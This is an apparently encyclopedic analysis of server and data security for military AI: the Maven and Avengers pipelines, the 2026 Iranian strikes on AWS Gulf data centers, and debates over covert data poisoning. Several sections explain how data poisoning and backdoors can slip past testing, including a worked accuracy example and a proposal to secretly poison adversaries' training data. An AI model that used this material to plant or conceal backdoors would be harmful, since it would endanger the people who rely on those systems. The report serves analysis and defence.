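# Security of training and inference servers and data integrity in military AI

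## How military AI depends on servers and stored data

Military AI is software that armed forces train on data and then use to sort intelligence, find targets, plan operations or steer unmanned vehicles. It runs on computers that need housing, power, network connections and administrators, and it uses stored data at every stage of its life. An enemy can stop the software from working by destroying those computers, or break into them to copy it or change what it does. Protecting military AI therefore requires defending data as well as buildings and networks, because a model learns its behavior from examples, and anyone who can alter the examples can alter the behavior. For this reason, *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and allied cyber agencies, recommends protecting data at every stage from planning to daily operation.

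Training uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Anyone who can alter the weights can alter the model's behavior. Inference is running the trained model to produce an output, such as a label for an image. A data store is any system that holds training data, sensor records, labels, or documents that a model consults while running.

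Two programs that find vehicles in drone video are fairly well documented. The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage by computer. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that runs on software from Palantir, a US data-analysis company. The platform includes more than 150 data feeds and the work of more than fifty companies, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026). Ukraine's counterpart, Avengers, consists of a store of labeled battlefield images and the detection models that the country's Ministry of Defence has trained on them.

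### The life of a model that finds vehicles

| Step | Machine or data store | Usual owner | What an intruder could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drone, ground station, video archive | Armed force | The footage, or the time and place recorded with it |
| Labeling | Labelers' computers and label database | Contractor | The name or outline of an object |
| Training | Processors, training data store | Armed force, developer or cloud company | The examples, the training software or the model that training starts from |
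| Storage of weights | Model repository | Armed force or developer | The weights |
| Deployment | Update server, field computer | Armed force and drone maker | Which version of the model a drone receives |
| Inference | Cloud server or onboard chip | Cloud company or unit in the field | Incoming video, the running model, or detections on their way to the analyst |
| Retraining | The training stores, with new footage | As for training | New examples and analysts' corrections |

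Much of Ukraine's military video passes through DELTA, the Ministry of Defence's combat data system. According to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the detection system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's own figure, finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. Some forces do not keep their recordings. When Maven's staff tried to build a model that finds submarines, they discovered that P-8 patrol planes wiped their hard drives after each mission, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book on the project.

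People then draw boxes around the vehicles and label them. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labeled images, and the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) says Maven's vision algorithms depend heavily on this work. Contractors do much of it. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, holds an NGA labeling contract worth up to $708 million. The company also offers approved users more than half a million hours of labeled drone footage from Ukraine, but its chief executive did not disclose where the footage came from. Anyone who trains on such a dataset relies on an outside party for its provenance, the record of where the data came from and who changed it.

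The labeled examples go into stores that many people can reach. Avengers Labs, the platform through which Ukraine shares its collection, holds 5 million labeled frames. In March, Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported that Ukraine was opening its battlefield data to allies, and in August the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* announced that Britain would be the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs. In the United States, NGA (2025) describes an unclassified "data lake" with nearly 200 terabytes of imagery and more than 200 users from government, industry and universities. Sharing on this scale helps developers build better models but gives a thief more accounts to steal. Corrupting a store is harder than copying from it because it requires permission to add or edit records, which few people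 have in a well-run store.

Developers rarely train models from scratch. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that most of the algorithms that guide Ukrainian drones on their final approach derive from free public models. Ukrainian developers retrain them on classified battle data, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone. Starting from public models saves time and money but brings in weights that outsiders produced. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that some Ukrainian companies train in a protected military environment. The Pentagon plans a similar arrangement, The Decoder reported, in which AI companies would train models on classified data inside accredited data centers while the Pentagon kept ownership of the data.

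Training produces a file, which for a vision model is often small enough to fit on a memory stick. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a plan for one common platform to manage labels, models and detections. That would simplify record-keeping, but an attacker who stole one administrator's account might then be able to reach all three. Hashes and digital signatures can show that a file has been swapped if somebody checks them.

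Deployment copies a model's weights onto servers or vehicles. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses how the Pentagon struggled to fit Maven's vision models onto drones from several makers, some of which preferred their own software. Each maker's update system is another route through which an attacker could install a false version of the weights.

During inference the model examines video one frame at a time. Maven's early detections flickered on the screen because the software found an object in some frames and missed it in others, Manson explained in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a yellow box in the current system marks a possible target and a human analyst reviews the label. The review can be quick. One officer described agreeing with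 the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept." in a passage from Manson's book quoted in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026).

New footage is then used to train the next version. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models were unsuited to snow and tanks. According to Bateman and Manson, US staff gathered more satellite images and had Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of vehicles heading to Kyiv. NSA guidance calls for repeating verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model. Overnight retraining leaves little time for that, and if a hurried analyst accepts a false detection, it can be used as a label in later training.

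### Where the computing happens

Large training sites have many processors in one place, and a military force can usually schedule work there in advance. Inference servers run in commercial or classified clouds and have to respond whenever an analyst needs them. Forces also put smaller computers on vehicles or at forward bases, an arrangement called edge computing.

The Pentagon rents much of its cloud capacity. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a contract called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, as Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes, and Maven's support for Ukraine cost $1 million a month in cloud bills. For classified work, Palantir and AWS operated the software platforms and cloud services that hosted the AI, according to Fortune (2026). Administrators run a cloud from its control plane, the layer that manages machines, storage and permissions.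 An intruder who controls it can switch off servers, copy disks or gain access to model weights without attacking any model directly. A breach of a whole platform can therefore matter more than the loss of one server. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported such a breach in November.

Classified networks also limit which models a force can use. Maven Smart System relied on one company's language model, Anthropic's Claude. CSIS reports that after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026, a senior official conceded that he could not easily start using other models, because integrating them into classified systems takes so much work. A force that relies on one model has no quick substitute if that model becomes unavailable.

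Video also has to travel to a distant central server, and the answer has to travel back. Just Security calls this delay, or latency, the key obstacle to using AI in highly time-sensitive operations. Jamming can cut the link altogether, and so can an attack on the data center, such as the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. Manson told Hendrix that the US is trying to build drones that could select and pursue targets by themselves in a war over Taiwan because it fears jamming. In Ukraine, an operator can already pick a target and let the drone correct its own course in the last stage of the flight. The models for this run on small, inexpensive chips and can lock on to targets up to 2 kilometers away, according to CSIS. NGA and the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps have a field prototype near Fort Bragg, North Carolina, that detects objects in tactical video.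 Its developers want soldiers to be able to make new models on the spot when communications are poor.

A drone that runs its model on board does not need a distant server during a mission, but the model's weights usually still come from a training site. A fault planted there reaches every drone that receives the weights, and a drone out of contact cannot download a correction. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may also recover the weights.

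### Four kinds of harm

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read data or a model. Integrity means that nobody has changed them without authorization. Availability means that they can be used when needed. NSA uses a wider definition of integrity, taken from the US intelligence community, that includes how far data can be trusted given its origin. The narrower definition helps separate whether data has been changed without authorization from whether it is correct. For example, if a tired analyst with proper access labels a bus as a tank, the label is wrong, but checks for tampering will not detect the error.

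Loss of service is a failure of availability, and users generally notice at once because detections stop. Theft of the model is a failure of confidentiality. The model keeps working, but an enemy who has its weights can study in private what it fails to detect.

Damage to integrity can lower a model's overall accuracy, for instance when someone scrambles many of the labels in its training data. Ordinary tests can reveal this, although the attacker may be content if commanders stop trusting the system. A backdoor (also called a Trojan) is far harder to notice because it is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. An attacker can plant one by changing the model's weights or by data poisoning, which means deliberately adding or altering data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wishes. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study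 for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, explains that such poisoning can appeal strategically because an adversary can put it in place early and leave it inactive until a crisis.

A model with a backdoor can pass testing if the test set doesn't contain the backdoor's trigger. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a test set holds 10,000 frames, half of them with a vehicle, and a sound model gets 9,500 right, an accuracy of 95%. A model trained on scrambled labels might get 8,000 right, and the testers would reject it. A model with a backdoor triggered by a certain painted pattern on a vehicle's roof also gets 9,500 right, because no frame in the test set contains the pattern. On 200 further frames of vehicles with the pattern, the sound model finds 190 vehicles and the backdoored model finds 4. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model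 does what the attacker wanted, is 196 out of 200, or 98%.

A few triggered vehicles in the test set would hardly help. If *p* is the share of test frames with the trigger, *a* the accuracy on all other frames and *s* the attack success rate, the overall accuracy is

(1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × (1 − *s*).

With 20 triggered frames in 10,000, *p* is 0.002, and the formula gives 94.8%. The score on a random sample of that size typically varies by about 0.2 percentage points by chance, which is as much as the backdoor changes it, so a tester who does not already suspect the pattern has no reason to investigate.

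### Tampering, honest error and drift

Military AI also often fails without enemy interference. In Somalia in 2017, Maven's first algorithms labeled clouds as flying school buses, and a year later in Afghanistan the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Kraus writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Spray on a camera lens could make the software on a drone boat lose the ship it was tracking. NSA guidance also lists duplicate records and missing metadata (notes on how and why someone collected the data) as causes that don't involve an attack.

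Drift is a different problem, which occurs when the world changes after training or the model is used somewhere new, and the incoming data no longer resemble its training examples. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the success rate of Maven models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Tanks with their turrets blown off caused similar problems in Ukraine. An enemy can produce much the same effect with camouflage, which changes the scene in front of the camera but not the stored data. The remedy is also similar, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* describes continued training on new footage to improve detection in such difficult settings.

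NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change suggests drift, while abrupt and dramatic change suggests that someone is trying to compromise the model. That seems reasonable for an office system, but it is a weak guide in war. A model's performance can drop suddenly without an attack when its unit moves to another continent or the first snow falls. A patient attacker can also corrupt data slowly, and a backdoor causes no visible change until its trigger appears. To tell drift from attack, investigators need records of which frames went into training, who labeled them, and which version of the weights was running at the time.

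### Kinds of evidence, and the limits of the public record

Strikes on data centers show how physical damage affects cloud services, but seldom show which military software was running inside. Legal and strategic arguments can explain why an enemy would want to attack and when the law permits it, but they are not evidence that anyone has. Reports of intrusions establish that somebody got in, but often leave unclear what they changed. Researchers can measure the effect of tampering precisely in a laboratory because they control everything there, so their results may not carry over to a guarded military system. Trials of detection methods cover only the attacks that the organizers thought to plant, and mathematical guarantees hold only as long as their assumptions do. An engineering design describes what a force could build, but outsiders depend on whatever audits and tests the government publishes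 to learn what it has built.

Much of the military record is secret. Kraus notes that the Pentagon classifies Maven's budget and that the project has for years been exempt from requests under the US Freedom of Information Act. Manson told Hendrix that even suppliers cannot see everything the military does with their tools in a classified setting. Much of what outsiders know about Maven comes from Manson's interviews, so the reviews and think-tank studies that draw on them add little independent confirmation. Armed forces also have a motive to hide a successful attack, because the enemy would learn that it had worked. Even after the highly visible Gulf strikes, Just Security found no public information on whether any military had been using the damaged data centers.

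## Data centers struck or cut off in wartime

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran retaliated against neighboring states with drones and missiles. Within two days it had damaged three AWS data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Reuters knew of no earlier case in which military action had disrupted a major US technology company's data center, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

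AWS divides its cloud into geographic regions, including separate ones for the UAE and Bahrain. Each region has at least three availability zones, each consisting of one or more data centers and meant to fail independently of the others. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that a region's zones all lie within 100 kilometers of each other so that data can pass between them with little delay. The data centers' guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders and do not protect against missiles.

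### The first strikes

Around 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, objects hit a data center in one of AWS's three UAE zones and started a fire, according to the company's public status log (AWS, 2026). For the first five hours, AWS described only a "localized power issue." Firefighters had cut power to both the building and its backup generators. AWS said customers already running software across several zones were unaffected, and it advised the rest to move to another zone or region.

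A second UAE zone lost power on the morning of March 2, about four hours after AWS repeated that advice. A zone in Bahrain failed at almost the same time, with the first log entries for the two failures three minutes apart. Many accounts, including Just Security's, date both UAE strikes to March 1, perhaps because AWS uses Pacific time, in which it was still the evening of March 1.

Later that day AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE and that a drone strike near a facility in Bahrain had damaged the company's equipment. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. Just Security considers it unclear whether the drone in Bahrain narrowly missed the data center or was aimed at something else. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Islamic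 Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. This claim doesn't settle what the drone in Bahrain was aimed at, because the IRGC had an interest in presenting any damage to an American company as intended.

Iranian state television gave a different reason, saying the IRGC had attacked the centers to identify their role in the enemy's military and intelligence work. If so, Iran did not know what the buildings were used for when it struck them, which bears on whether the strikes were legal.

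### Later strikes and disputed claims

On March 23, Amazon confirmed a second disruption in Bahrain and attributed it to drone activity in the area (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). The company did not specify the location or any damage (Arab News, 2026, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*). The cause could have been a direct hit, a near miss or damage to the local power supply.

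Iran also published lists of targets. About ten days after the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim named around 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle, according to SMEX, a digital rights organization based in Lebanon. Most of the sites were connected to AI development or regional cloud services. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres in Dubai* (2026) reported that the IRGC threatened 18 technology companies on March 31. They included Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Tesla and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain*. The lists are good evidence that Iran wanted to threaten the technology industry, but weaker evidence that it knew where military computing took place, since one of them included Tesla, a carmaker.

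The next attack in Bahrain came a day after the second threat. The country's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on one person familiar with the matter, of damage to Amazon's cloud operations. Regional outlets cited by MEA Tech Watch placed the fire at a site of the telecom company Batelco that also houses AWS equipment. Both reports can be true, because cloud companies often rent space in other firms' buildings. On April 2 the IRGC claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain. AWS later confirmed that it had lost a second Bahrain zone in April, which took the whole region offline. AWS did not link that loss to this fire, though the timing makes a link likely.

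In the same statement the IRGC claimed a strike on an Oracle data center in Dubai, but the evidence for this strike is much weaker. Dubai's government media office denied the claim that evening, according to Airwars, a group that monitors harm to civilians in war. Two days later the media office reported limited damage to a building that houses Oracle's offices, with no injuries. Lokmat Times' *Iran Attack* (2026) attributes the damage to falling debris and adds that the media office had dismissed reports of an IRGC attack in Dubai as "fake news." An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point states that an attack damaged an Oracle data center. But it also places Iran's threat against the 18 companies after that attack, when the threat came first, so the essay is a poor basis for rejecting Dubai's account. Dubai's government has its own reasons to play down attacks, but it has confirmed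 damage only to an office building.

Less is known about US and Israeli attacks on data centers in Iran. SMEX cites "civil society reports" that US and Israeli forces struck at least two in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the IRGC. It gives no dates and does not describe the damage or what the computers were used for. The claim is plausible, but there is very little evidence for it. Attacks in the Gulf are probably better documented because AWS has paying customers who need to know when a service is down, while an IRGC site would have no reason to publish a status log.

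### What Amazon could not restore

AWS's estimates of the repair time grew. On March 1 it expected power to return in the UAE within hours, and on March 2 it estimated at least a day. On April 30 it said repairs in both regions would take several months. By then it described the UAE region as unable to support customers' applications reliably and the Bahrain region as unavailable.

On September 15, 2026, AWS announced that it had permanently lost data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone to be hit. Work continued on the other two UAE zones, including one that had been running normally in early March but that AWS now counted as affected. The company promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, and by mid-November it had posted nothing further about either region.

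Most customers had already moved, either from backups or by copying data while they could still reach it, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). AWS did not say how much data the others lost. Before the September announcement, MongoDB, a database company that runs on AWS, had told customers in its notice *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that there were no recovery options for data present only in Bahrain.

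By March 3 AWS had changed its storage software so that customers in the UAE could save and retrieve new files, but retrieving many older files depended on repairs to the damaged buildings. A military that kept its training data in such a region could have continued to save new drone video while being unable to retrieve its archive of labeled images. The archive may also hold the only record of who labeled each image. A large archive takes much longer to copy to another country than a small vision model does, and it has to be copied before the attack.

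### Why redundancy failed

AWS generally sets up its services so that losing one data center would be "relatively unimportant," Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan. Its main storage service, S3, spreads data across a region and can survive the complete loss of one zone. On March 1, S3 kept working normally after the first strike. Error rates rose sharply only when the second zone failed.

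This design works well when failures are independent, as when a cooling pump breaks in one building. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given period. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

Now suppose instead that about half of each zone's risk comes from war. There is a 1% chance of a military campaign against the region, and during a campaign each zone has a 50% chance of being knocked out. Without a campaign, each zone has a 0.5% chance of failing from ordinary faults. Each zone on its own still has a total risk of about 1%, so an engineer who looked at the zones one at a time would notice no difference. The chance that all three fail, however, is now

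0.01 × 0.5³ + 0.99 × 0.005³ ≈ 0.00125,

or about one in 800.

| Illustrative outcome | Independent failures | Same risk per zone, about half of it from a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three zones fail | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 200 |
| All three zones fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 800 |

More zones in the same region would not help much against a campaign of attacks. A fourth zone would only halve the risk of losing them all, because the same enemy can reach it too. If zones failed independently, a fourth would make a total loss a hundred times less likely.

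The zones also depended on each other, so damage in one affected customers in the others. After the first strike, customers throughout the UAE region had trouble assigning network addresses, and some could not detach addresses from machines that had lost power. Customers who moved to the surviving zones competed for the same spare machines, and AWS told them to expect delays or choose a different machine type. After the second strike, nobody could start a new machine anywhere in the region, although machines already running in the third zone should have been unaffected. The console and command-line tools for managing systems were also disrupted when customers needed them to get their data out.

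Even a second region did not always keep a service running. The software company Kong, whose Middle East service went down with the UAE zones, tried on March 2 to move it to Bahrain. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records that critical AWS services there were not responding. By that evening the company had a read-only version running, so customers could not change their settings. Bahrain was in a different country and AWS region from the failed zones, but within range of the same Iranian drones.

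Timing also affected the losses. Bahrain lost its first zone in March and its second in April, and AWS says most customers moved out in between. In the UAE, the two failures were only about 17 hours apart. An enemy that hit every zone within minutes would leave customers no time to copy their data, so the losses in the Gulf probably understate what a well-planned attack on a region could destroy.

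AWS advised customers to recover from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. A backup protects data only if it is out of the enemy's reach, complete before the attack, and usable without the damaged region's management tools. Running inference from a distant region adds delay and makes the service more vulnerable to cut links. Hardened or more widely dispersed sites are another option.

### Whether the strikes affected military AI

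No public evidence shows whether the Gulf strikes affected any military AI. AWS's list of disrupted services in the UAE included Bedrock, which gives customers access to ready-made AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to train and run their own. Its list for Bahrain included SageMaker and Ground Station, which receives data from satellites. Armed forces could use any of these services, but so could a bank or a weather company, and AWS did not name the affected customers. Most of the publicly identified users are civilian, such as the taxi and delivery platform Careem and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay.

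The United States may not have lost much. Just Security notes that US rules require cloud contractors to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official authorizes an exception. So if US forces used the Gulf sites, they more likely ran AI there than stored data. Reports suggested that during the war they kept using Claude Code, an Anthropic product that runs mainly on Amazon's cloud. That makes some dependence on Amazon likely, but it doesn't show which data centers they used. The UAE, Bahrain and other states may have followed different rules.

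### Moving data abroad and losing a supplier

Ukraine faced a similar threat in 2022 and moved its data before much of it could be destroyed. Ukrainian law had required government data to stay on servers inside the country. About a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament changed the law to let agencies use commercial clouds, and ministries then copied important records to data centers elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft, which hosted some of this data, later reported that Russia had targeted a government data center with a cruise missile early in the war.

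The case is good evidence that a government can protect its records by moving them out of range, and that it must get legal permission early. It is weaker evidence about military AI. A population register or tax record is still useful if it takes a second longer to load, but a model that guides a drone in flight may not be if its output arrives a second late. A force could reasonably keep training data and spare copies of weights abroad while running its most urgent inference close to the front.

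Moving data to a foreign company's servers creates a different risk because the company may stop providing the service. On September 25, 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. The unit was Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. Just Security, which dates the cutoff to October, writes that the Israeli military had reportedly used Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and to run an OpenAI language model. Microsoft acted after press reports about the surveillance and continued to provide other services to the ministry.

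Microsoft could remotely disable the unit's storage in the Netherlands, which a drone could not easily have reached. A supplier's decision can also apply to every zone and region at once, so spreading copies across one company's cloud gives no protection against it. In the earlier calculation's terms, the supplier is another common cause of failure. The harm is usually easier to repair than fire damage, because the machines are intact and the customer may have time to retrieve its data. Israel's military also used Amazon's cloud, so it had at least one possible alternative.

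Strikes and supplier cutoffs call for partly opposite precautions. Keeping everything on military premises near the front prevents a supplier from cutting off service but gives the enemy a few fixed targets. Relying on one foreign cloud avoids creating those targets but leaves the force dependent on the supplier. A force can reduce both risks by keeping a complete copy of its data and weights with a second supplier or in its own distant facility, as long as it also has processors there and has tested that its software runs on them.

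## Why an enemy would attack servers and data, and when the law allows it

The Gulf strikes disabled equipment, but an enemy could instead leave it running and steal or corrupt its data and models. These aims require different kinds of access and differ in how soon the victim notices, how long the harm lasts and how easily the attacker can deny responsibility.

| Aim | Access needed | Visibility | Duration | Deniability |
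|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy | A weapon within range, or an account with permission to delete files | Immediate | Until the force restores service elsewhere; permanent for data with no other copy | Low for a missile, higher for a cyberattack |
| Steal | Permission to read files | Often none | Until the owner replaces the model; longer for intelligence records | High |
| Corrupt | Permission to add or change records, or a public source that developers will copy | None until the model fails, and perhaps not even then | Until the force retrains from clean data | High unless someone finds the altered data and traces it |

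### What an enemy gains

Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College give reasons an enemy would destroy data centers in their essay for the Modern War Institute. Data centers are large, fixed and costly to build, and an enemy can also reach them through the local power, water and data lines they depend on. One attack harms every organization that uses the site. New construction will concentrate even more value in single sites, such as a planned campus in Texas designed for 11 gigawatts. The Project Rainier site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, already has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Sites of this size are hard to hide, and *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR),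 notes that their owners did not design them to withstand military attack.

The military effect of an attack depends on whether the servers train models or run them. Destroying a training site delays the next models but leaves those in the field working, so it matters most in a long war. If the enemy destroys inference servers, their output stops at once. According to *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), AI systems reportedly helped US forces find and rank about 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran. An opponent facing that pace has reason to disable the servers, even for a day.

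An enemy may not be able to reach data centers safely. Vogt and Kollars expect most American and Chinese data centers to be on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding points out that technology companies have no air defenses and proposes that the United States treat an attack on critical American companies, which she does not name, as an attack on the country. Such a threat can deter only an attacker who expects to be identified, so it would work better against missile strikes than against data poisoning. Cloud services can also depend on servers abroad, and UNIDIR warns that an enemy might strike servers in a neutral state to cut off its opponent, which could widen the war.

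Attackers can have motives largely unrelated to military AI. A Georgia Tech researcher suggests in the Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* that Iran may have wanted to punish the UAE for its ties to the United States. Sometimes an enemy would rather capture the equipment intact. Vogt and Kollars think seizing the new data centers in southern Taiwan could become one of China's objectives in an invasion.

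Stealing a model exposes its blind spots and saves the thief the cost of training one. An intelligence service with a hidden account on a data store can keep reading it only while the store is running, so the service has a reason to argue against bombing it.

Corrupting data appeals to an enemy mainly because, as Hershkovitz argues, an attacker can often do harm cheaply, while the defender has to pay for detection, verification and restoration. The attacker may not need to break into a military network if it can place false material where developers will later collect it. Errors in a poisoned supply or maintenance model can look like ordinary drift, and analysts may be unable to check a poisoned satellite model against conditions on the ground for months. Hershkovitz adds that even the suspicion of corruption does damage, because commanders slow down, overrule the software or stop using it.

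That argument is about what an attack costs, and a cheap attack can still fail. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory have modeled how one country could degrade another's AI through strikes, cyber operations, economic pressure and propaganda. Help Net Security reports that they regard poisoning as a low-cost method but have left it for later work. Their model maps which resources depend on which, without numerical simulation, so it can identify plausible targets but cannot show whether an attack would succeed.

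### Chinese writing on attacking and protecting AI data

Chinese military writers have combined several of these aims in a single concept. In May 2025 the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) recommended "counter-AI" operations that attack an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power all at once, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). Operations against data include inserting corrupted examples and changing how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Operations against algorithms use inputs that exploit a model's weak points. Operations against computing power can use missiles, hackers, or electromagnetic noise that floods the battlefield and that processors must sort through. A 2024 study by PLA researchers also lists data pollution and backdoors among its techniques.

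The PLA exercises that Defense One describes involve fooling sensors, which requires no access to a server. At the Zhurihe training grounds, one side set out decoy guns and false signatures. The other side, using AI-assisted targeting, fired on them, gave away its own positions and lost more than half of its fire units. The published writing is good evidence that the PLA considers enemy AI data a target, but weak evidence that it can reach that data. A newspaper series also doesn't show that the PLA has ordered such attacks.

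Chinese writers also worry about their own systems. An article on the military forum page of PLA Daily (2020) lists the risks of AI in war. It describes breaking into and sabotaging a potential enemy's systems as normal in war, and warns that algorithms built on big data are still fragile when the data are poisoned. Defense One reports more recent guidance on how PLA units should collect, label and track data.

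China's Ministry of State Security publicly warned about polluted training data on August 5, 2025. An expert quoted by Science and Technology Daily (2025) said pollution could come from deliberate poisoning or careless collection, and that a polluted model's output could end up in the training data of later models. In *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025), an expert listed national defense among the fields at risk and warned of campaigns to insert content contrary to China's "core socialist values." Chinese concern about poisoning therefore covers political control as well as sabotage.

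Some of China's opponents have similar ideas. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in a journal of Taiwan's navy, 張 urges the navy to use data contamination and deception to undermine the AI that the PLA uses to simulate battles.

### A proposal for covert poisoning

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison the training data of its adversaries' military AI. Because models are trained long before a battle, data poisoned in peacetime could already be causing errors when the fighting starts. For example, a drone might fail to recognize American vehicles.

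Conti expects a benefit even if the adversary becomes suspicious. If its officers stop trusting the software, they have to go back to slower human analysis. If they keep using it, they make more mistakes. Searching for the poison would take far more resources than the United States used to plant it. Conti considers an engineer working inside the adversary's program the surest way to plant the poison, though also the hardest and riskiest.

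Operations under the proposal would fall under the US law on covert action, in Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal finding by the president and notification of Congress. Conti would also have planners follow the main principles of the law of armed conflict before any war begins, when the law does not yet require it. They would target only military systems and design triggers to work only in clearly defined military situations. A supporter could add that the alternatives are often worse, since bombing a data center can kill its staff and shut down banks, while blinding a targeting model might save lives on both sides.

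Conti wants data poisoning confined to military systems, but military training data are usually the hardest to reach. Public datasets and models are much more accessible, and civilians and allies use them too. Hershkovitz describes how corruption in a single source can spread to thousands of dependent systems across defense, energy and government. Ukraine's drone developers, for instance, start from free public models, so poisoned data meant for a Chinese or Russian program could end up affecting the weapons of an American partner. Using an agent inside a closed military program would avoid most of this spread, but few operations will have one.

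The effect is also uncertain. Conti rejects the claim that poisoning would "ensure misidentification" and says only that it may make errors statistically more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that false records have a 50% chance of entering a training set. If they do, they have a 60% chance of getting past its filters, then a 50% chance of affecting the version the enemy deploys, and finally a 40% chance of mattering in a battle. The chance that the whole operation succeeds is

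0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06,

or 6%. That might justify a cheap operation, but no commander could safely send a tank column forward on the assumption that enemy drones will miss it. The attacker may also learn nothing about how far the poison got, since checking requires access to the finished model.

A narrow backdoor that makes an enemy's model overlook American tanks gives the United States an advantage. General sabotage that makes the model less accurate may also cause it to mistake buses for tanks, and an enemy that keeps using it may kill civilians. Conti acknowledges that an adversary could keep using a corrupted system and blame the United States for the deaths. The risk to civilians and the potential blame are reasons to prefer narrow backdoors, but these probably require better knowledge of the enemy's data.

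Conti also concedes that adversaries could retaliate in kind and that the United States is particularly vulnerable because its military AI relies on open, commercial and foreign data. The disagreement is partly over whether American restraint would change what others do. The PLA's writings support Conti's view that adversaries are interested in poisoning anyway, but they don't show that an American campaign would leave the United States better off, since the country with more open data has more to lose if poisoning becomes routine. Conti accepts that poisoning could erode trust in AI worldwide but considers this justified by the need to protect US forces.

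Title 50 governs who in the US government may authorize covert action, so presidential approval does not settle whether an operation is legal under international law. Conti does not discuss whether sabotaging another state's systems in peacetime would violate its sovereignty. During a war, the law of armed conflict would apply, but lawyers disagree about how it treats changes to data.

### The legal test for a data center

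By October 2026, attacks on data centers had spread beyond the Middle East. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) lists Russia and Ukraine alongside the Gulf, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines how those two countries justify their attacks. Michael Schmitt wrote or co-wrote several of the main legal articles on the subject, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent authors.

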